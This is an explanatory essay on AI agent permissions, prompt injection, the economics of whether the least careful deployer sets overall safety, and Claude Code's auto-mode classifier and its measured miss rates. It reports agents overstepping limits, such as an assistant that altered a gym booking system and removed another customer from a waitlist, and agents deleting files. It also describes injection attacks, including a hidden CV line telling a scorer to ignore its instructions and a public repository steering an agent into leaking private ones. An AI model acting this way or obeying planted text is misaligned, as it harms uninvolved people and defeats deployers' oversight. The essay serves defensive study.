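# How AI agents are given permissions, and whether the least careful deployer decides how safe they are

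## What AI agents are given access to, and who grants it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and given a task, which it pursues by choosing its own actions. While a chatbot can explain why a program fails, an agent can also open the program's files, change them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again without anyone typing between steps. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and decides what it may access. Deployers range from hobbyists to banks, and include AI laboratories that run their own models internally.

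The damage an agent can do depends heavily on what its deployer lets it access. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States put this first among the risks they described in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, but noted that organisations often grant it anyway when designing a system.

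### Tools, credentials and autonomy

Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that prints the wrong date on invoices. The agent runs on the developer's laptop. It can read and edit the shop's code, run commands in a terminal, and reach the shop's account with a cloud provider, which holds the order records and the customer database. The developer has granted three separate permissions, although it may have felt like one.

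An agent's most visible permissions are the tools it is given. A language model produces only text, and the software around it, called the agent framework, turns some of that text into actions. The framework therefore determines which actions are available. Some tools are narrow, such as one that reads a single file, while a terminal gives very broad access because it can run any program on the computer. Agents can also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count of MCP servers in the tens of thousands.

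A tool lets the agent send a request, and the cloud provider decides whether to carry it out based on the credential sent with it, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers, and this is often far wider than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. If a user connects an agent with an older type of token that has the broad "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools.

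Parkinson and colleagues use "effective authority" to mean everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential it can reach. By that definition, a cloud key left in a settings file on the laptop is part of what the agent has been granted, even if the developer had forgotten it was there.

Autonomy is how much the agent may do before a person has to approve. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action, and the framework can show one before every command, only before risky ones, or never. Frameworks usually bundle such choices into permission modes, which determine which actions run freely, which need approval and which are blocked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats autonomy as a separate dimension of delegation. It also argues that actions nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email, need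 stricter safeguards than drafting the email does. An agent that has to ask before it touches the shop's customer database poses a much smaller risk than one with the same tools and key that does not have to ask.

Approval prompts only work if somebody reads them, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who must approve a stream of actions they did not start will tire and start approving them without checking. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Its limits apply whatever text the model produces, and they don't depend on a person's attention. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has both controls. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask, for instance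 before leaving the sandbox. Network access is off by default, and on a user's own machine the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project. With those settings, the shop's agent could edit code and run tests freely, but it could not touch the cloud account until the developer agreed.

### Least privilege

The standard rule for how much access to grant is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege.

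Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system should deny all access except what it explicitly permits, because the designers of a large system will always overlook something. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people quickly notice when a system wrongly refuses access, but when it wrongly allows access, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. Similarly, an agent with far too much access fixes the invoice bug just as well as one with the right amount, so nothing prompts the developer to check its permissions.

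Even ordinary software usually has more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had excess access. Limiting an agent's access is harder because nobody knows in advance what steps it will take. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so an administrator can list what it needs. An agent looking for the cause of faulty invoices might find it in the code, in a time-zone setting on the cloud server or in the order records, and each requires different access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts an ordinary app, which gets its own part of the file system, with a language model, which in effect represents all possible programs at once. An agent typically has the same access to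 all its tools whether or not the task needs them.

Developers are tempted to grant broad access because flexibility makes an agent useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls least privilege "both more important and harder to achieve" for agents, and breaks the rule into several levels. For the shop's agent, these would cover which tools it sees, whether the current step needs the terminal, which server or file the command names, how much of the output goes back to the model, and how much authority any sub-agent receives. Newer systems try to narrow access at each step of a task. This requires an estimate of what each step needs, which can be too tight, stopping the work, or too loose.

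Agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that would work, either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes further training so that agents tolerate temporary failures and use a stronger tool only as a last resort.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

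An agent can have exactly the access its task needs and still use it on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

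Nobody had broken in, and every check worked as intended. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the company and some from the customer, but no way to show which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, and didn't have one.

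In agents, the same weakness takes the form of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions instead of the deployer's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. A customer of the shop could likewise type an instruction into an order's delivery notes, which the agent may read while it looks for the date fault. If the agent followed that instruction, it could use its key to the cloud account on behalf of a customer who has no access to it.

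David C argues that Hardy's problem had a fix and this one may not. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in boundary between them, which makes it an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to do anything the agent's tools allow, and place the firm limits outside the model. David C also recommends that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is a good rule, but the shop's agent would lose its cloud key on opening a customer's order, quite possibly just when it needed the key to finish the repair.

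### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

Reading private files and sending messages each do little harm without the other. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three things that are dangerous together: private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The shop's agent has all three, each for an innocent reason: the customer database, the delivery notes, and a terminal that can send a web request to any address.

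Giving an agent access to both public and private repositories has already caused trouble on GitHub, where a malicious instruction in a public repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token that could only read the one public repository would have prevented this, but that the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which needs write access.

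Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns the idea into a design limit. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. Including "change state" makes this broader than Willison's version, because it also covers an agent that deletes records without leaking any. An agent keeps what it has read in its working context even after a permission is revoked, so Parkinson and colleagues would count a property as held until the session ends. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing agents one at a time can miss a combination of properties spread across several. For example, one agent may have no access to sensitive data but have the authority to approve another's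 request for it.

Models have become much harder to fool. In August 2026 Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 injection attempts failed against three of Anthropic's models in the automated permission mode of its coding agent. This is strong evidence that the models resist the 72 scenarios in the test, but weaker evidence that they resist new attacks. Willison suggested one such attack, a malicious software package whose instructions look like a routine step before running the tests. A month earlier Ayush Paul had got the Claude chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by leading it through a website one letter at a time. Anthropic has since fixed this vulnerability. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which appeared in June 2026, instead limits outgoing network requests,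 so planted text may still distort an answer but there are fewer ways for data to get out.

### The chain of grantors

The company that developed the model made some decisions about the agent's access before the shop's developer did. It can train the model to refuse some requests and to give less weight to instructions it finds in data, but it cannot know which tools people will later attach. Willison observed in 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed most of the leaks in their own products but could not protect users who combined tools themselves.

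The framework's author sets the defaults, which apply when the deployer chooses nothing, and decides which looser settings to offer. OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off, but a user can remove that restriction in seconds by choosing "Full access" from the same menu as the default permissions.

A cloud platform, or a service such as GitHub, has firmer control over what an agent can do. It checks requests against the credential's scope and can refuse any that fall outside it, even if the agent was persuaded by something it read. But the customer chooses the scope. GitHub offers a token that can only read one repository, and it also accepts an older kind that gives access to all of them.

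The company that employs the developer can narrow the choices again. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's rules for its own use of Codex. They permit only the sandbox modes "read-only" and "workspace-write", block a public text-sharing site, and require approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar domain. Employees cannot simply override such rules. For example, Codex users may write their own policy for the automatic reviewer that judges risky actions, but the employer's requirements take precedence, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. People further down the chain often loosen settings, but they cannot loosen one that someone higher up has locked, and a person working alone has no employer to lock it.

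The individual user picks a mode from those still available, answers the approval prompts, connects extra tools and leaves keys in files. The agent may then pass authority on to sub-agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and to require an expiry time and a record for any further delegation.

Permissions can also become outdated if no one reviews them. The same agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only at initial deployment. Later, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of that access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. The company's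 approach violates another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, which requires checking every access and being cautious about relying on remembered approvals.

A loosely granted permission can harm people who had no part in granting it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, an action its user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. This is a small example of spillover harm, which falls on people other than the deployer who granted the permission.

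Careful and careless deployers often use the same models and frameworks, and both can cause harm of this kind. The weakest-deployer problem is the claim that overall safety depends on the precautions of the least careful deployers, not on average or best practice. Is that true, and if so, can anything get those deployers to take more precautions?

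## Whether the least careful deployer sets the level of safety

The weakest-deployer problem concerns how the separate precautions of many people combine into one level of safety. Economists studied this question long before AI agents existed. Sea walls, military alliances and computer networks all provide shared protection, but each participant decides alone how much to contribute. The effect of the least careful participants depends on how the contributions combine.

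### Three ways that care adds up

A public good is a benefit that people share whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that this is only one possibility. Varian applied this idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using the walls of a city as an illustration.

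Under the total-effort rule, everyone's protection equals the sum of the care each person takes, as with a single wall whose strength depends on the combined work of its builders. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the care taken by the least careful person, as when a wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the care taken by the most careful person, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

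The safety of AI agents can depend on many people's combined efforts, on the least protected agent, or on one person's work. When users of a framework report malicious packages to a common blocklist, every report adds a little protection. When a team's agents all hold the same database password, an intruder needs to get it from only one of them, so the whole team is only as well protected as its most exposed agent. When one researcher finds a flaw in a framework and its author releases a fix, everyone who updates benefits.

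Varian worked out how much care people choose if each compares the value v of a working system with the cost c of a unit of effort. If reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work and everybody else free rides. If it depends on the weakest link, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level, since nobody gains by exceeding it. When people's costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high ratio, which makes a total-effort system more reliable, and someone with a very low ratio, which makes a weakest-link system less reliable. If agents followed the weakest-link rule, safety would tend to fall as more people deployed them, even if no existing deployer became less careful.

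Hirshleifer found, however, that groups fall short of the ideal amount of a public good by less under weakest link than under the ordinary sum, and by most under best shot. People who know that the group's result depends on their own contribution cannot leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed the pattern in experiments. It holds only if people know that the result depends on them and care about it, and a hobbyist who turns off approval prompts at home may do neither.

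### Why careful deployers might lower their standards

The minimum-effort game shows how a group can get stuck at a low level of care that none of its members wants. Each player i chooses an effort xᵢ and receives

b · min(x) − c · xᵢ

Here min(x) is the lowest effort anyone chose, b is what each unit of that minimum is worth to every player, c is what a player gives up for each unit of their own effort, and b is greater than c. Suppose everyone has chosen the same level e. A player who goes one unit higher gives up c more and gains nothing, because the minimum stays at e. A player who goes one unit lower saves c but loses the larger amount b, because the minimum falls too. No player gains by changing alone, whatever the value of e, so every level of effort that all players share is an equilibrium.

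Groups do better when they settle on a higher level, because each player then receives (b − c)e, which rises with e. With b = 3 and c = 1, a group that settles on level 10 gets 20 each, and one that settles on level 2 gets 4 each. But a player who chooses 10 when somebody else chooses 2 ends up with −4. Doubts about other players therefore lower effort, especially in large groups. With these numbers, if each of the other players has a 1% chance of dropping to level 2, choosing 10 is worse on average than choosing 2 once the group has more than about 110 members. In laboratory experiments, large groups do tend to end up at low effort.

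According to Varian, players reach the best of the equilibria if they move in turn and can see what earlier players did. Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects also moved in sequence, which may help explain why they cooperated so well. But deployers rarely see one another's permission settings. The game also assumes that care is worth the effort to everyone. A deployer who values the shared minimum at less than c will choose zero whatever the others do, so better coordination won't raise the minimum.

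Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied a more direct way for one party's carelessness to hurt another. In their main example, two airlines decide whether to screen the bags they check in, but neither can screen bags transferred from the other. The numbers are deliberately large for illustration. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance (p) of losing a plane to one of its own bags and a 10% chance (q) of passing a bomb to the other airline. The loss (L) is 1,000, and screening costs 185.

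If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than its cost of 185. If the other airline does not screen, screening saves only 180, because there is a 10% chance that the plane is lost anyway. So both airlines may screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither may, at an expected cost of 280 each. Both outcomes are equilibria, since neither airline gains by changing alone. There are two equilibria whenever the cost of screening lies between pL(1 − q) and pL.

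The effect is stronger on a computer network because one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same values, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks makes protection worth 200 to an owner whose 49 neighbours are all protected, but only about 1 if none of them are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same mechanism to show that financial firms, each deciding alone, would invest too little in securing their AI agents.

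All of this assumes that a precaution stops harm that starts with the deployer who takes it, but not harm that comes from others. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this case with vaccination, which protects people against infection by others, so careless neighbours give a person more reason to get vaccinated. Precautions for agents include both kinds. Requiring approval before an agent sends email mostly protects other people, while a sandbox also limits what the agent can do after reading something malicious. To the extent that precautions work like vaccines, one deployer's carelessness should make others more careful.

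Self-interest can also restrain those who create a danger, if the disaster would harm them too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the less restrained firm sets the risk for both. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while. Most deployers of agents have less reason for restraint than these firms, because loose permissions seldom threaten their survival and outsiders can't see them.

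### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also take too little care even when all its members mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers N people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but estimates its value with some error. If the action is harmful and each person has an independent chance p of judging it good, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

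In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would act wrongly about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In 1859 many people in Australia could have released rabbits into the wild, and it took only one to do it, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm.

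Something similar could happen with agents on a shared system. If ten engineers each consider giving an agent an administrator's key and nine decide against it, the tenth could still grant it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone demand stronger evidence before acting. In their model, the value a person should estimate an action to have before taking it rises from 0.54 when two people can act to 1 when four can. The principle also applies in reverse, when one over-cautious person can block something useful.

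Critics have raised two doubts. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people suffer less from the curse if they learn from what others do, since others' inaction is a warning. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The first doubt is weaker for permissions, because the tenth engineer may never learn that nine colleagues considered the key and decided against it.

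### When a few careless deployers dominate

Suppose 1,000 deployers run agents for a year, and deployer i has a chance pᵢ of causing a serious incident. If the incidents are independent, the chance that nobody causes one is the product of everyone's chances of avoiding one. The chance of at least one incident is therefore

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means that the terms for all the deployers are multiplied together. Let 990 of the deployers be careful, with a risk of 0.01% each, and 10 careless, with a risk of 5% each. Then P is about 46%. If all 990 careful deployers halve their risk, P only falls to 43%. If the ten careless ones instead get their risk down to 0.01%, it falls to 9.5%. Reforming just one of the ten does about as much good as halving the risk of all 990.

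This example is closer to a total-effort problem than a weakest-link one. For small risks, P depends almost entirely on the sum of the pᵢ, to which the careful deployers contribute 0.099 and the careless 0.5, so P falls whenever any deployer becomes safer. If safety depended only on the least careful deployer, reforming one careless deployer would achieve nothing while nine others stayed careless. A thousand deployers who all had the average risk, about 0.06%, would produce nearly the same P, 45%, so average risk is a good guide to overall safety. The typical deployer's risk and the average level of precaution are poor guides, because the few deployers who take very little precaution can account for most of the risk.

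By the same calculation, careful deployers can cause more incidents than careless ones if there are enough of them. A million careful deployers with a one-in-a-million risk each will cause one incident on average, while ten careless deployers with a 5% risk each will cause half of one. The careless deployers are 50,000 times as risky, but the careful ones outnumber them by 100,000 to one. In the first example, the careless were 500 times as risky and were outnumbered by only 99 to one. The careless cause more incidents only when the ratio of risks is larger than the ratio of numbers, so a popular product with a tiny flaw in its default settings could easily cause more incidents than all its reckless users.

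Both calculations assume that incidents are independent and equally harmful, but a bank's agent can do far more damage than a hobbyist's. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who pick the target with the highest expected value, which may be a moderately secure financial institution rather than the most vulnerable target. Deployers who use the same framework share its flaws, so one bug could cause thousands of incidents in a day, affecting careful and careless deployers alike.

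### The claim applied to AI agents

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest statement of the weakest-deployer problem for agents, arguing that the security of interacting agents may be no better than that of the least secure component. A single MCP server with malicious tool descriptions compromises every agent that connects to it, and a single deployer running unaudited agents contaminates the environments that others share. Under these conditions, "compliance by major actors is insufficient". Regulators usually concentrate on the largest firms, which would leave the danger in place.

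Their best evidence for a true weakest link is work by Jones and colleagues, which concerns models rather than permissions. An attacker split a harmful project between two models. A capable model trained to refuse harmful requests did the difficult steps that looked innocent, and a weaker, more permissive model did the easy steps that were openly malicious. Neither model could have done the whole project alone, but the capable model's refusals offered little protection once any permissive model was available.

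Other evidence in the same paper fits a milder version of the claim. In a simulated chemical laboratory run by seven agents, one compromised agent could cause an explosion by passing malicious instructions to the rest. With no defence, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7% of cases. This rose to 83.3% when the researchers gave the agents a false memory of having refused such an instruction, and to 90.0% when the memory also included warning the others. So one compromised agent endangered the whole laboratory, but the other agents' precautions reduced the risk, which could not have happened if the least careful agent alone set the level of safety.

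*Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the proverb on teams of five agents that wrote software together. The researchers replaced strong models with a weaker one, first in one role at a time and then in several. A weak engineer made the project fail, while a weak product manager or project manager only made the results worse. A team with several weak members did worse than it would have with only the weakest of them, and its performance roughly matched the product of the individual effects. The experiment measured ability, not safety, but P in the worked example also comes from a product, and in both cases the result depends on how many weak members there are and what damage each can do.

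Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe security across all agents as a public good, in which anyone who pays for monitoring gets only a fraction of the benefit. If safety follows this total-effort rule, it depends on everyone's combined care rather than on the least careful deployer, so getting the major actors to comply helps a great deal even if it is not enough.

### Reasons to doubt the claim

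When an agent deletes the wrong files, they often belong to its own deployer. If most losses fall on the deployer, careless deployers have a strong reason to improve. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) writes the total damage from a breach as (1 + e) times the deployer's own expected loss, where e measures the harm to outsiders, and the deployer's incentive to prevent breaches matches the total damage only when e is zero. New deployers also have no experience to learn from, and even established ones learn slowly when incidents are rare. A deployer with a 5% risk each year has a 77% chance of going five years without an incident, and may well conclude that the permissions were fine.

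Another objection is that most people on the internet ignore most security advice and nothing happens to them. If security is only as good as the weakest link, *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* asks, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, answers that attackers are scarce and have costs. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Criminals who want money must also find victims worth attacking. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking, and one attempt in 20 has to succeed, they need a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among other users. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) concludes that someone who attacks large numbers of people faces the sum of their defences, not the weakest link. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open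 a bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs more than it brings in.

This explains well why so many careless people have escaped harm, but it may apply only partly to agents. Herley classed attacks that require researching a victim or writing a tailored message as ones that do not scale, because they take human effort for every target. AI can now do much of that work. An agent can also delete a database without an attacker's involvement. And attackers can use an otherwise worthless target to attack others, as the Mirai software did with insecure home cameras and routers.

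Hardening a target helps its owner, but it is less clear whether it helps anyone else. In *The Adversarial Discount*, each defender's investment pushes attackers towards other defenders, so they all spend too much trying to be less attractive targets than the others. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, each airline spends too little on screening because part of the benefit goes to the other airline. For agents, a precaution's effect on others depends largely on whether it stops an attack or only diverts it. A narrower credential limits what any intruder can do with it, but an attacker who finds one shop's agent well protected can try another shop.

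Finally, most deployers may not choose their own settings. If nearly everyone keeps the defaults of a few frameworks and cloud platforms, those suppliers decide how much care most deployers take, and a regulator could quickly contact them all. Heal and Kunreuther show in a more general model that a small group can sometimes tip everybody else into taking precautions, and that the smallest such group is also the cheapest to persuade. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that did not comply. A cloud platform could similarly refuse agents with unlimited, permanent keys. But the weakest-deployer problem concerns deployers who change the defaults, and safer defaults would not help with them.

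### What would count as evidence

Incidents would support the view that the least careful deployer sets overall safety if a few deployers with unusually loose permissions caused most of the harm, and if that harm reached people who had taken sensible precautions. Tightening typical users' settings would then barely change the total harm. If most incidents instead happened to people using ordinary defaults, the number of users would matter more than the recklessness of a few, and a supplier could prevent much of the harm by changing one default setting.

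If the view that deployers learn is right, losses will stay mostly with the person who granted the permission, and that person will grant less afterwards. Repeated incidents at the same companies would be evidence against this view, as would other companies in the same industry carrying on as before. If the view that targets can be hardened is right, an uncontrolled agent will usually fail against a well-protected system. Serious harm to an outsider with narrow credentials and good isolation would be evidence against that view.

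To assess the view that a few suppliers decide how safe agents are, we need to know how many users move away from the default settings, and in which direction. If 1% switch to a mode without approval prompts, they could still cause most of the incidents, provided that each of them is more than 99 times as likely to cause one as a user who kept the default. Reports of individual accidents can show that a careless deployer harmed an outsider and how it happened, but they cannot settle this question, because a count of accidents is of little use for estimating risk without a count of the people who used the same settings and had none.

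## Claude Code: from asking the user to automated review

Usually only suppliers know how many of their users abandon the default settings, but Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code, its coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before nearly every action that could change something. Even so, by that summer a quarter of interactive sessions started with these checks off. Those sessions would cause most incidents if each were more than three times as likely to cause one as any other session. Anthropic then changed the default so that a second AI model decides whether to approve actions.

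### Modes, rules and the sandbox

Claude Code has six permission modes.

| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network |
| Accept edits | Edits files and runs common file commands in the working folder without asking |
| Plan | Investigates and proposes changes, but edits only after the user approves the plan |
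| Auto | Acts without routine prompts while a second model, the classifier, reviews its actions |
| Don't ask | Refuses anything that would need a prompt, which suits unattended jobs |
| Bypass permissions | Runs almost everything immediately, with no review |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in auto mode first applies the deployer's rules. A deny rule blocks a command in every mode, even bypass. An ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user first, and an allow rule normally lets the command run. Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules in auto mode, such as one that permits any Python program, because such a program could do almost anything. Next, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, except for a list of protected ones. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually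 tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The sandbox is a separate layer that applies once a command is running. Suppose the online shop's agent tries to run a test script that also contacts an unfamiliar address. If the classifier wrongly approves the script, the sandbox can still stop the connection, because sandboxed commands have no network access by default. When *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented Claude Code, users had to switch the sandbox on themselves.

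The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, and that planted instructions come in through tool output. As a result, the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

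The review starts with a quick yes-or-no filter that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the slower pass also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and the full process missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let it overwrite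 the project's history.

### How users had loosened their settings

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier count. This alone does not prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, because most concern harmless commands and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But users can reject a plan just because it is poor, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

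The settings people chose are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This figure combines very different risks, since it may include both someone who silenced one prompt about running tests and someone who never leaves bypass mode. It is more worrying that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these sessions probably ran in disposable, isolated environments, the only place Anthropic recommends using the mode, but the figure does not separate them from sessions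 on people's own machines.

Anthropic had already studied how people grant autonomy in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more used it in over 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds.

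Anthropic interpreted this as trust building steadily, but added that some users may have been changing a default they disliked. Experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but stepping in comes too late if the agent has already deleted something that has no backup.

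It is harder to establish how much harm the looser settings caused. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them (28%) the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files. The 28% is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, but this does not show that unchecked sessions are hardly riskier than the rest. The two figures come from different sources, and people who switched off the prompts may be less inclined to report incidents.

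### The change of default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan. At the time, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the old default, a prompt for every file write and shell command, "purposefully conservative" and recommended using the new mode in isolated environments. In June, the mode became available on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where deployers had to opt in (Anthropic, 2026).

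On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October it said that most of its Claude apps would do the same within a week for Pro, Max and Team users.

By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan and every supported cloud platform for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor with a recent version of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* lists the platforms as Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. On all of these except Claude Platform on AWS, auto mode works only with newer models, and sessions with older ones start in Manual mode. Sessions also start in Manual mode if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, or if a script runs Claude Code with nobody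 present. In these scripted sessions, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the deployer has arranged for it in advance. Administrators can set a different default for their organisation, or turn off auto mode or bypass mode.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment comparing people with the classifier on the same dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

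The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
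| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

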